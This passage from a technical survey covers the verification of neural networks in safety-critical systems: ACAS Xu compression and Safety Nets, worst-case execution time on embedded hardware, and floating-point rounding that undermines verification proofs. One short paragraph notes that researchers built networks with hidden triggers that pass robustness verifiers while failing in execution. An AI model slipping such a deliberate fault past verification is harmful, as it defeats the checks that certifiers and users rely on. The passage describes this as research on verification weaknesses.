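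For each box, they listed the advisories that the table gives at the corners. A solver then worked out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside the box. The network passed for that box if all of them were on the list. For each network design, DeepPoly, a fast tool based on abstract interpretation, settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes. The solvers Reluplex and Planet then took 48 to 63 hours to settle the rest.

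This proof covers every point in the boxes, including those between grid values, but allows some leeway. In 87% of the boxes, the table has only one advisory, so the network has to match it. In the others, the network may give any of the corner advisories at any point. If one corner has "strong left" and another "strong right", the network passes with either. The proof also covers only one pair of speeds. Damour and colleagues argue that this pair is usually the worst case, but acknowledge that a Safety Net for actual use would have to cover all situations.

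*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* replaces the solver with a sweep that runs the network on every grid point and stores each mismatch. The study covers two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, or 2.15 million in total. VCAS has nine networks with 4,053,465 points each, or 36.5 million. At the speeds measured on a workstation processor, running the networks on every point would take less than a minute for HCAS and about half an hour for VCAS.

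In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point before looking it up in the store, so the network only receives inputs that the sweep covered. The sweep's results hold in flight provided the aircraft's computer produces the same outputs as the machine that ran the sweep. Bak and Tran relied on the same kind of rounding for their closed-loop proof, and *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) also applies it to the ACAS Xu networks.

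HCAS has one grid value for every 9 degrees of direction, so rounding can shift the intruder's assumed position by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 25,000 feet, that is almost 2,000 feet sideways. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the original table-based implementations interpolate between the scores of neighbouring grid points instead of rounding. The Safety Net matches the table exactly at the grid points but may give different advice from an interpolating system between them.

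### What the Safety Nets save

Designers of a Safety Net train the network on the same grid points they later check. Their aim is for it to memorise the table, which would normally be a serious mistake but is safe here because there are no new examples for the network to fail on. The networks in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* learn only which advisory is best, not the scores. In smaller networks, this reduced the typical share of points in the store by at least a factor of ten.

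| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VCAS store is large because 2.23% of 36.5 million points is still more than 800,000 entries, and each takes about 280 bytes in the study's search structure. An entry needs only 17 bytes to hold its four coordinates and advisory. The whole VCAS system would take about 20 MiB in a format that compact, by the study's estimate.

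Both totals fit into the 512 MB of a current flight management computer. The study also compares them with the 4 GiB that a purely table-based ACAS X needs, and reports a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. This comparison is misleading because the 4 GiB are for a much larger system whose tables hold a score for every advisory, while these Safety Nets return only the best one. Storing only the best advisory at each grid point, at one byte per point, would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS, less than half the size of its Safety Net. For VCAS, it would take 34.8 MiB, or 17.4 MiB at four bits per point. If the system needs only the final advisory, the networks therefore save no memory in the form tested.

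They might do so in a full-scale system, but these results cannot establish that. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* warns against using its sizes as estimates for a certified ACAS X. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the standard covers speeds from 0 to about 1,013. HCAS also ignores intruders beyond 56,000 feet, although the standard requires surveillance out to about 85,000. With comparable grid spacing, the full range of conditions would give about 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu that has its own network, instead of 53,792. If a network still got 99.65% of those right, the store would need 4.2 million entries for that part alone, or about 880 MB at the current HCAS size of roughly 210 bytes per entry. A richer table would probably also be harder to learn.

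Speed is less of a concern. Computing one output took 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS on the workstation's processor, and the system needs one output a second. A graphics processor was slower, at 33 and 57 microseconds, because moving the data to it took more time than it saved on such small networks.

Published memory figures for Safety Nets on ACAS Xu itself are harder to interpret. Boniol and colleagues give at least 65 MB per table, while *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* attributes a figure of 122 to 218 MB to Damour and colleagues. The two figures are for different systems. The 65 MB figure comes from Arthur Clavière's 2023 doctoral thesis and applies to a setting that fixes one of the table's parameters. Damour and colleagues fixed three, so they had far fewer boxes to store.

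Networks account for almost all of the 122 to 218 MB, and these figures are almost certainly too high. Damour and colleagues put the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues tested at 150 MB, but those networks take only 2.4 MB in total. One of the designs that Damour and colleagues selected has exactly the same layers as those networks, and 122 MB would hold about 2,300 copies of it. Two of the paper's authors list much lower figures for the networks elsewhere, 2.4 MB in Claviere's *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (2020) and 3 MB in Pagetti (2023). A mix-up of units or an inefficient file format could explain the difference.

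The size of the stores is also unclear. Damour and colleagues report 974 kB for the original networks, which implies, at their 24 bytes per box, that about 40,600 of the 304,000 boxes failed. They report about 4 kB for their own two designs, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives 162 kB and 39 kB for the same designs. All of these stores are small compared with the original tables, but they cover only one pair of speeds.

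### Replacing the network with a decision diagram

Boniol and colleagues drop the network and compress the table without changing any of its advisories. They use binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which represent a yes/no function as a series of tests on single bits. A BDD resembles a decision tree, but different branches can lead to the same test, so the diagram can store identical parts just once.

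Suppose an aircraft must turn if the intruder is near and is also either ahead or closing in. With y for "near", x for "ahead" and z for "closing in", the rule is (x and y) or (y and z), the function that Boniol and colleagues use as their example. A full decision tree for three bits has seven tests. A BDD that tests y first needs only three:

| Test | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y: near? | no turn | go to x |
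| x: ahead? | go to z | turn |
| z: closing in? | no turn | turn |

If the intruder is not near, the diagram gives its answer after one test, because x and z no longer matter. The order of the tests affects the diagram's size. Testing x first, then y, then z gives a diagram with four tests, because it needs a separate test of y for each value of x. For a given order, each function has exactly one smallest diagram, which makes it easy to check whether two functions are the same.

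To apply this to ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues number the grid values of each input and write the numbers in binary. The table has 10 values for the time to loss of vertical separation, 41 for distance, 39 each for direction and heading, and 12 for each speed, so a state takes 30 bits. For each of the five advisories, they build a diagram that evaluates to true exactly where the table gives that advisory.

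The diagrams can be small because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. Ordinary binary makes this harder to exploit because neighbouring numbers can differ in many bits. For example, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, which differ in all three bits. Boniol and colleagues therefore use Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in exactly one bit (3 is 010 and 4 is 110), so neighbouring states tend to share more of the diagram.

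The order of the bits also affects the number of tests. For the table whose previous advisory is "strong right", the first order gave 902,180 tests, and a standard reordering algorithm reduced this to 483,638. The algorithm moved the bits for the time to loss of vertical separation towards the end, which suggests that this input has relatively little influence on the advisory. The designers of the networks had split them by this input, and Boniol and colleagues suggest that another split might have worked better.

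They then confirm that every state has exactly one advisory, so they can leave out one of the five diagrams. If the other four all return "no" for a state, it must have the fifth advisory. Two extra bits at the top select which of the four remaining diagrams to run. An answer therefore takes at most four passes of 32 simple tests each, or 128 in total, compared with 13,000 multiply-adds for a network.

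A program turns the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code. Boniol and colleagues ran this code on every entry of the tables and found no differences, so the check covers the running program as well as the mathematical diagram. No reviewer could usefully read this much code, but the comparison with the tables makes that unnecessary.

### Memory and speed compared

Each original table takes 944 MB. The nine networks that replace it take about 0.5 MB, and its decision diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB. The five diagrams together take about 12 MB.

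Like the Safety Nets, the diagrams do not store the scores, so the fairest comparison is with a plain list of advisories. At three bits for each of the nearly 90 million states, such a list would take about 34 MB per table. The diagrams are 12 to 19 times smaller than this list. Comparing them with the 944 MB would greatly overstate the compression.

Boniol and colleagues also measured execution times on 10 million random states, using the table for "strong right". The following times are in microseconds.

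| Hardware | Networks, mean | Networks, maximum | Diagram, mean | Diagram, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, Intel Core i7 | 1.6 | 3,010 | 0.45 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 16,358 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 5,267 | 2.9 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 4,574 | 5.4 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 1,400 | 3.1 | 188 |
| ZCU102 FPGA | – | – | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The original table averaged 123 microseconds on the desktop, with a maximum of 7,964, and did not fit on the embedded boards at all.

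The slowest run in these tests took about 16 milliseconds, far less than the one second available. The true WCET could be higher than this measured maximum, but with so much margin, speed is little reason to prefer one representation over another for this system. Speed would matter if the same processor had to do a lot of other work.

The comparison between networks and diagrams also depends on the software, because the networks ran on a general-purpose library while the diagrams ran as code generated for the purpose. Some of the network times cannot be right. The fastest run on the BeagleBone Green took 1.125 microseconds, which would mean more than 11 billion multiply-adds a second on a small embedded processor. Claviere lists the networks' running time as 0.97 times that of the tables, but Boniol and colleagues found the networks almost 80 times faster on average.

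The diagrams probably contribute little to the long maximum times on ordinary processors. On the desktop, 128 tests should not take 2.6 milliseconds, and it is more likely that the operating system interrupted the program. The results on the FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture, support this explanation. There the diagram ran as a dedicated circuit, controlled by a program that ran without an operating system, and all times fell between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds.

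But this one diagram used more than 70% of the FPGA's on-chip memory, which holds about 4 MB. A working system needs all five diagrams, because each advisory determines which table applies next. The five would not fit on this chip together, and keeping some in external memory could make the timing less predictable.

### What an exact advisory leaves out

The diagrams store only the winning advisory, and this prevents them from handling more than one intruder. ACAS Xu deals with several intruders by combining their scores. Suppose these are the scores for two intruders, where lower is better:

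| Advisory | Intruder A | Intruder B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 90 |
| Right | 12 | 15 |
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 10 |

The best advisory is "left" for A alone and "clear of conflict" for B alone. But "left" is terrible for B, and "clear of conflict" is terrible for A. "Right" is the best overall, whether the system adds the two scores or uses the worse one. The system can't work this out from a diagram that returns only "left" and "clear of conflict". Safety Nets whose networks learn only the best advisory have the same problem.

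Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more bits per state and make the diagrams substantially larger. To save space, they suggest separately handling the large regions that are always "clear of conflict". Without scores, the diagrams also cannot interpolate between grid points. This does not affect the result if the system uses the nearest grid point, as Boniol and colleagues describe. If the real system interpolates, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that earlier implementations did, the diagrams are exact only at the grid points.

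### When the reference tables fail the properties

A decision diagram also makes it possible to check properties of the tables themselves. Boniol and colleagues build a second diagram for the states that a property covers and a third for the advisories it allows. They then combine the three to find covered states where the table gives a forbidden advisory. The property holds if there are none; otherwise, each such state is a counterexample that anyone can look up in the original table.

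They applied this to the ten properties from Katz and colleagues. Six held on every table to which they applied, and four failed on some:

| Property | Previous advisories for which the table fails | Earlier result on the networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: low score for "clear of conflict" | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right | holds for 41 of 45, timeout for 4 |
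| 2. Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right | holds for 1 of 36 |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | weak right, strong right | holds for the one network tested |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | weak left, weak right | timeout for the one network tested |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties proved on the networks do not hold for the tables the networks are meant to reproduce, but the results conflict less than this suggests. Katz and colleagues proved property 5 only for the network for the previous advisory "clear of conflict", and the table for that advisory satisfies it too. The property fails only where the aircraft was already turning right, which no proof had covered.

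Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so Boniol and colleagues cannot have checked them as Katz and colleagues wrote them. The results for the two properties are identical, which suggests that Boniol and colleagues checked the same statement about the final advisory for both. A table could violate that statement and still satisfy the original property 1.

An exact reference can help trace a network's errors to their source. The network failed Property 8 but the table satisfies it, so compressing the table into the network introduced the error.

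The tables are easier to check than the networks partly because they have far fewer states, but this can also make a successful check less meaningful. Boniol and colleagues add an eleventh property, that a slower intruder directly behind the ownship should lead to "clear of conflict", and it holds for all five tables. The property covers a range of directions only 0.01 radians wide, about half a degree. The 39 directions in the table are more than 9 degrees apart on average, so the result almost certainly depends on at most one of them. A property whose range contained no grid value would hold automatically.

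Damour and colleagues treat the tables as the requirement the component should be checked against, because they are part of a standard that the authorities recognise. They object that the ten properties have no explicit link to that standard and are not enough to certify a system. This is a strong argument for checking a compressed version against the tables, which give the required answer in every grid state. The ten properties leave most states unconstrained, so a network could satisfy all ten and still disagree with the tables in many places.

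But a perfect copy also reproduces any mistake in the table. Comparing the copy with the table cannot reveal such a mistake, but checking the table against an independently written property might. When the table violates a property, aviation experts have to decide which of the two is wrong. For property 5, the table may well be right, since an aircraft already turning right may not need a stronger turn. Either way, no component can match the current tables exactly and also satisfy property 5 for every previous advisory.

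The choice would be harder without a reference table. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* proposes learning a better policy from the original problem, including encounters with several aircraft, instead of compressing the standard table. A better policy would have to disagree with the table in some states, so engineers could no longer test it by checking for exact agreement. They would again have to write properties that specify what the system should do.

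## From a verified network to running code: execution time and rounding

The solvers that prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but the vehicle runs a program that takes time to compute an answer and rounds most of the numbers along the way. A proof about the formula doesn't cover execution time or rounding. Execution time hardly matters for ACAS Xu. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* works through a case where time is tighter, a model racing car that has to steer ten times a second using a 50 MHz processor.

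### From Keras to Patmos

The car drives along a track 1.5 metres wide. Its laser scanner measures the distance to the walls, and a neural network turns those distances into steering commands. At its top speed of 2.4 metres per second, the car covers 24 cm between commands. One late command only introduces an error, but the errors from repeated late commands can add up until the car crashes.

Developers train such a network in Keras, a widely used Python toolkit. To run it on a small computer, they often use TensorFlow Lite, which reads the network from a file and executes it with general-purpose code. TensorFlow Lite needs Linux, and a background process reclaims unused memory while the network runs, so nobody can derive a firm limit on the execution time. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* presents Keras2C, which converts the saved network into a C program that can run only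 that network. The program consists of simple loops of fixed length and needs no operating system.

The program then runs on Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis. Patmos loads whole functions into its cache, a small and fast memory, whereas most processors load code in short pieces as needed. Loading whole functions makes it much easier to work out when the program has to wait for code.

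### Deriving a bound without running the program

Static timing analysis computes a WCET from the compiled program and a model of the processor. The analysis tool splits the program into blocks, which are runs of instructions without jumps, and records which block can follow which. The order of blocks is hard to determine for an interpreter, because it depends on the file the interpreter is reading.

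The tool then needs a maximum number of repetitions for every loop. In a network layer, these limits are the number of units and the number of inputs to each unit. Both are available when Keras2C generates the program.

The tool next works out how long each block can take. Processors work on several instructions at once in a pipeline, so a block usually takes less time than its instructions would take separately. But an instruction that needs an earlier result may have to wait for it. The time to read from memory also varies. Suppose a read takes 1 cycle if the value is in the cache and 20 if it is not, and each slow read brings eight neighbouring weights into the cache. Reading eight weights in a row then takes 20 + 7 = 27 cycles. If the tool cannot establish that the weights stay in the cache, it has to count eight slow reads, or 160 cycles.

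On some processors, counting every doubtful read as slow can underestimate the worst-case execution time. A fast read can change the order of later instructions so that the whole program takes longer, an effect called a timing anomaly. Processors without such anomalies are much easier to analyse, because a tool can add up the worst cases of the individual parts.

Finally, the tool looks for the slowest path. There may be far too many paths to list, so it treats the number of times each block runs as an unknown and maximises the total execution time, subject to the loop limits and the rule that the program leaves each block as often as it enters it.

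Take a layer with 100 inputs and 50 ReLU units. Let each multiply-add cost 8 cycles, the remaining work for each unit 12 cycles, and the ReLU 2 cycles for a positive sum and 3 otherwise. The bound is

50 × (100 × 8 + 12 + 3) = 40,750 cycles.

If every sum is positive, the layer takes 40,700 cycles. The input can therefore change the running time by only about 0.1%. Dense networks, in which every unit reads all the outputs of the previous layer, suit static analysis because they do nearly the same work for every input, unlike programs that search or sort, which may take far longer on some inputs than on others.

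### What the analysis gave for the race car

The race-track network has 24,320 connections, each with one weight. With fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as whole numbers with an agreed scale, the analysis gave a WCET of 82.83 ms. The network therefore meets its 100 ms deadline, leaving about 17 ms for reading the scanner and setting the steering. The bound is about 170 cycles per connection. Assuming 2 cycles per multiply-add would have given a time of about 1 ms.

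With floating-point arithmetic the bound was 3,235 ms, in which time the car could travel almost 8 metres. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* attributes the high figure to the difficulty of predicting how long floating-point calculations take. The real maximum may be much lower, so the program might still meet the deadline, but the analysis cannot guarantee it. There is a similar gap for LeNet-5, a small image classifier with 60,000 parameters, whose bounds are 752 ms in fixed point and more than 30 seconds in floating point.

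The study also timed a million runs of each network on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. It labels the slowest runs "WCET" (worst-case execution time), but they are only the longest times observed. All times below are in milliseconds.

| Network | Connections | Keras2C, mean | Keras2C, slowest run | TensorFlow Lite, mean | TensorFlow Lite, slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 9 | 0.0023 | 0.06 | 0.027 | 15.10 |
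| Adder | 15 | 0.0026 | 0.064 | 0.024 | 10.06 |
| Rabbit | 576 | 0.026 | 0.14 | 0.046 | 10.15 |
| Wolf | 840 | 0.037 | 0.13 | 0.048 | 13.07 |
| Race track | 24,320 | 0.98 | 1.401 | 0.096 | 2.269 |

TensorFlow Lite ran the race-track network ten times faster on average than the Keras2C program, but its slowest run took longer than the slowest Keras2C run. The TensorFlow Lite results also show why an observed maximum is a poor substitute for a bound. The slowest run of the network with 9 connections took almost seven times as long as the slowest run of the one with 24,320. The larger network does far more work, so the most likely explanation is that the delays that affected the smaller network's runs did not happen to occur during its own.

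If a million runs are independent, typical of actual use, and all meet the deadline, they support 95% confidence that fewer than about three runs in a million miss it. At ten commands a second, that would still allow a miss roughly every nine hours of driving.

A derived bound also has weaknesses, because it holds only if the processor model is correct and may be much higher than the true maximum. The study gives no measured times for Patmos, so it is unclear how much of the 82.83 ms the network ever uses.

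Some engineers combine the two methods by measuring small blocks of code and then using static analysis to add up the results. *Machine Learning-based Hybrid Worst-Case Resource Analysis for Embedded Software and Neural Networks* (Huybrechts, 2022) replaces the measurements with a learned model that predicts an upper bound on each block's execution time. Engineers can then estimate the total time before they have the hardware, but the predicted bounds are not guaranteed to hold.

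### Several cores, one memory

ACETONE is a code generator for aircraft systems that works much like Keras2C. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) designed it to produce C code that preserves the trained network's behaviour, and used the OTAWA tool to derive the WCET in *ACETONE*. That version used a single processor core. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extend it to several cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, because the aircraft industry is moving to multicore processors and is not yet ready to use dedicated accelerators.

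The extended generator assigns layers to cores and sets their order of execution before the flight. Cores pass results to each other through arrays in shared memory. Each array has a flag that shows whether the sender may write or the receiver may read. Passing data takes time, so the generator sometimes assigns the same layer to several cores to avoid transferring its result.

The test network was based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier in which some layers form parallel branches. OTAWA's bound was 29.0 billion cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four, a reduction of 8%. Two early layers accounted for 83% of the single-core total, and the generator could not split them across cores. In the part with parallel branches, the bound fell by 46%. Even at a billion cycles a second, the four-core bound is about 27 seconds, so this network is far too large for most control tasks on such hardware.

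The figures are also not bounds for the chip Aït-Aïssa and colleagues tested on, because OTAWA has no model of that chip and they compiled the code for a simpler processor. They assumed that a margin added to every WCET covers the delay cores cause each other, and did not analyse that delay.

That margin may have to be large. Suppose a memory access takes 10 cycles and four cores take turns. A core may wait for the other three, so the access can take 40 cycles. If the analysis must assume this every time, a program that spends most of its time reading weights gains little or nothing from the extra cores. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues saw signs of such interference in their measurements. The cores slowed each other down heavily while loading the input. One of the later layers took about 500,000 cycles in nine of the ten runs, but much longer in the other. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often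 this happens or how bad it can get.

*MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik et al., 2025) avoids the problem by changing the hardware. Each computing core has its own memory, which no other computing core can access. A separate management core moves data between these memories and the main memory on a timetable computed in advance. The cores are free of timing anomalies. Only the main memory has variable access times, so the timetable has to allow for its slowest response.

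Kirschner and colleagues ran a large matrix multiplication 100 times on each version of the processor and found very little variation in execution time. They have not run a whole network or derived a WCET for one, because the compiler that would produce the timetables does not exist yet. Adding cores also stops helping at some point. With 16 cores instead of 8, the wiring became so congested that the maximum clock rate fell from 168 to 118 MHz, and the multiplication needed only slightly fewer cycles.

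### Graphics processors and early exits

Graphics processors (GPUs) run large networks much faster than ordinary processors, but Kirschner and colleagues consider them unpredictable because of how they execute programs and share memory. Networks that run at the same time also compete for the same computing units. *DARIS* (2025), which presents a GPU scheduler, notes that running one network at a time makes timing more predictable but wastes capacity, while run-time estimates that allow for competition tend to be far too high. The scheduler uses the longest recent run time as its estimate, which is reasonable for the soft deadlines it is designed for.

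Some of the variation in run time comes from the CPU, which runs the control loop that starts each computation on the GPU. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) moves this loop onto the GPU. For three common image classifiers, the standard deviation of the run time fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, and programs on the CPU no longer caused long delays. The run time still depends on the contents of the GPU's cache and on competition for its memory. These results are measurements, so they do not give a bound on the run time.

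Safety measures can make the timing problem worse. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) explains that an international technical report on AI and functional safety proposes running several different networks and combining their outputs by vote. The system must then compute several outputs before the deadline instead of one.

A network's execution time can also vary by design, because some networks stop after a few layers if a check shows that the output is already confident enough. Suppose a full run takes 10 ms, and a check after 4 ms takes another 0.5 ms. If nine inputs in ten exit at the check, the mean falls to 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 5.1 ms. But the WCET rises from 10 to 10.5 ms, which makes a hard deadline more difficult to meet. Kirschner and colleagues' timetables also require that the flow of data does not depend on the input, so networks with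 early exits, or programs that skip multiplications by zero, would need extra assumptions.

### When the program computes a different function

The race-track network met its deadline only when it used fixed-point arithmetic. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* describes the generated code as functionally equivalent to the trained network, but gives no limit on how far the fixed-point outputs can deviate from the trained network's outputs. Other researchers had already proved properties of a controller for the same track, but their proofs covered only the controller's mathematical model.

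Floating-point programs also deviate from the model. The usual 32-bit format stores a number with 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but above that only every second one. The number 16,777,217 lies exactly halfway between two that the format can store, and the standard rule rounds it down to 16,777,216. A program therefore computes

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0.

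With exact arithmetic, the answer is 1. Two units are enough to build this into a network:

h = ReLU(x + 16,777,216), y = ReLU(h − 16,777,216), with x between 0 and 1.

Over the real numbers, y always equals x. If the system raises an alarm whenever y is above 0.5, a solver can correctly prove that every x above 0.5 triggers the alarm. But in 32-bit floating point, y is 0 for every permitted x, so the alarm never sounds.

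The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 correctly gives 1, but (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0 because the sum in parentheses is rounded to 16,777,216. Software libraries and compilers may reorder long sums to make them faster, so two programs can run the same network and return different outputs.

Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, but small rounding errors are common. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* using SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. It divides x by 1 + |x| and should never decrease as x grows. In 32-bit floating point, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A proof that assumes SoftSign never decreases would not be valid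 for the program.

### Counterexamples to proved robustness

A classifier is robust at an input if no change smaller than a given size ε alters its answer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) credits Jia and Rinard with first showing that rounding can defeat complete verifiers of this property. A complete verifier can determine how far an input is from the point where the network's answer changes. Jia and Rinard used this to find inputs for which that distance is just over ε. The verifier certifies such an input as robust, but rounding changes the answer for some other input within ε of it. The changes they found were large enough to matter in practice.

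Later researchers built networks with a hidden trigger, so that a verifier declares the network robust at an input even though the running program has a counterexample there. Szász and colleagues then showed that the order of operations, mixed number formats and other software details can also mislead verifiers when someone has designed the network to exploit them. A network from an untrusted supplier could therefore pass verification and still contain a deliberate fault.

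Murray asked whether a more cautious method would avoid the problem. The method uses the margin, which is the winning class's score minus another class's, and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. If the margin is 2.0, the constant is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the answer stays the same. The constant has to hold for all inputs, so it usually overstates the change near any particular one. That overestimate might have left enough room for the rounding errors.

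Murray tested a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified and that does its own calculations with exact fractions. Starting from an image, he found a nearby one with a different label, then searched along the line between the two for the point where rounding changes the answer. He found counterexamples to the certifier's guarantees for all three image classifiers on which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated it. In 32-bit arithmetic the values of ε were far too small to matter in practice, but in 16-bit formats some were large enough to be meaningful. The certifier's proof still holds, because Tobler and colleagues state that it assumes a network with exact arithmetic.

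The same gap affects most of the results from VNN-COMP. Murray reports that almost none of the competing tools account for rounding in the networks they verify. PyRAT, one of the tools that solved every ACAS Xu problem in 2026, guards against rounding errors in its own calculations, but its guarantee still applies to a network that computes with real numbers.

### Adding a margin for rounding

Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error and subtract it from the margin. Let D be the largest possible error after one layer. The next layer can amplify it by a factor α and add a new rounding error β, so the error after that layer is at most

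αD + β.

The calculation starts with D = 0 at the input and continues layer by layer. The final check must allow for errors in two runs of the network, one on the original image and one on the altered image. In the example above, the margin is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the certifier no longer approves the image if the two errors together could reach 0.6.

This stricter check correctly rejects all of the counterexamples that Murray tested, but it also rejects some images that may well be robust. The table shows the share of 10,000 test images that the certifier approved in each set, for networks that run in 32-bit floating point.

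| Images | Approved without rounding margin | Approved with rounding margin | Average increase in required margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 4% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 109% |

The networks are the same in both columns, so the difference is a loss of proofs, not accuracy. Murray attributes the large drop for CIFAR-10 to its larger images, which have 3,072 input values instead of 784. More inputs make the sums longer, so more rounding errors can accumulate.

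With 16-bit numbers, the certifier approved no test images. The method works only if the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the relative rounding error of one operation, is well below 1. For 3,072 inputs, this product is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1.5 in the more precise of the two common 16-bit formats. Small devices often use short number formats, so the method would fail on many of them.

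Before deployment, engineers can recover some of the lost proofs by running the network a second time with 64-bit numbers. This measures the rounding error on the original image almost exactly, although the altered images still need the general bound. With this method, the network classified correctly and the certifier approved 25.57% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 35.95% if rounding is ignored.

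ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for floating-point rounding, reached 47% on a sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images. But it checked a smaller set of changes to each image, and it needs tens of seconds per image, compared with about a millisecond. Murray's margins also depend on the program following the standard floating-point rules, so they do not cover the departures from those rules that Szász and colleagues exploited.

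### Verifying the program itself

A more direct approach is to verify the C code, including its number formats and the order of its operations. Many tools already check ordinary C programs for bugs. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 programs, which range from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. About half of the programs satisfy the stated property, and the rest violate it.

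Manino and colleagues knew the correct answer for each program in advance. They checked functions with a single 32-bit input by running them on all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values. Other programs were constructed to have a known answer. For example, 96 of them encode logical formulas as ReLU networks, using a corrected version of the encoding from Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness proof.

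On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. More than a fifth of their verdicts were therefore wrong, which is unacceptable for tools that are supposed to provide proofs. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Some lack full support for standard mathematical functions such as the exponential, but supplying the code for these functions made little difference.

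These tools face a harder task than the solvers in VNN-COMP because they must account for the rounding in each operation and for how the program uses memory. Manino and colleagues found that most of the tools improved considerably after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023. But software verification cannot yet replace the proofs over real numbers for networks of practical size.

### Choosing the arithmetic to fit the proof

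*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) derives the number format from the safety proof. It first proves that the system stays safe even if the controller's output is wrong by up to a stated amount δ. The tool Daisy then generates fixed-point code, choosing enough bits for each number to keep the total rounding error below δ. The safety proof therefore also applies to the code, although the code computes slightly different outputs from the original network.

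The first step can fail even for a controller that is safe in theory. Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can only move towards a wall. If the robot is 5 cm from the wall and chooses a new speed once a second, its highest safe speed is 5 cm per second. A rounding error that raises the speed to 5.1 cm per second makes it hit the wall. Slowing down earlier is not enough, because small errors can still push the robot forward until it has no room left, so it needs to be able to reverse.

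They found the same weakness in a published safety model for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. The model counted a situation as safe even if the car had to brake at exactly full strength to avoid a crash, so any small shortfall would cause one. Teuber and colleagues revised the model before they verified the network.

When a network chooses between a few fixed actions, even a tiny error can change the choice if two actions have nearly equal scores. No number format prevents this completely, so the proof has to show that both actions are safe wherever an error of up to δ could switch between them.

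The method worked for two cruise-control networks and two of the VCAS networks. The times below are for a single run of each step.

| Network | Proof without errors | Proof with errors up to δ | Code generation | Cycles per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 1.0 min | 1.0 min | 2.0 h | 579 |
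| VCAS, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 |
| VCAS, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 |

The proofs cover an unlimited period of operation, whereas many closed-loop analyses cover only a fixed time. The proofs take longer when they allow for errors.

The main benefit of the method is the guarantee rather than efficiency, because the hardware savings were mostly small. For a simple robot controller, a permitted error of 0.25 reduced the format from 32 bits to at most 17 and the running time from 68 cycles to 30, but the networks needed almost as many bits as before. Cruise control used 29 to 32 bits per number, and the VCAS networks would need 42 if all their numbers had the same length. Varying the length saved between 2% and 6% of the bits and almost no time.

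Fixed-point code also adds whole numbers, so a sum is the same in any order, provided that no sum exceeds the format's range. Engineers can therefore compare a circuit with a software model bit for bit, as the developers of the CMS particle-detector filters do. Teuber and colleagues compiled their code for an FPGA, where the network becomes a circuit that does not share its computing units with other programs. They describe the hardware compiler's cycle counts, shown in the table, as exact. At 100 MHz, 567 cycles take less than 6 microseconds.

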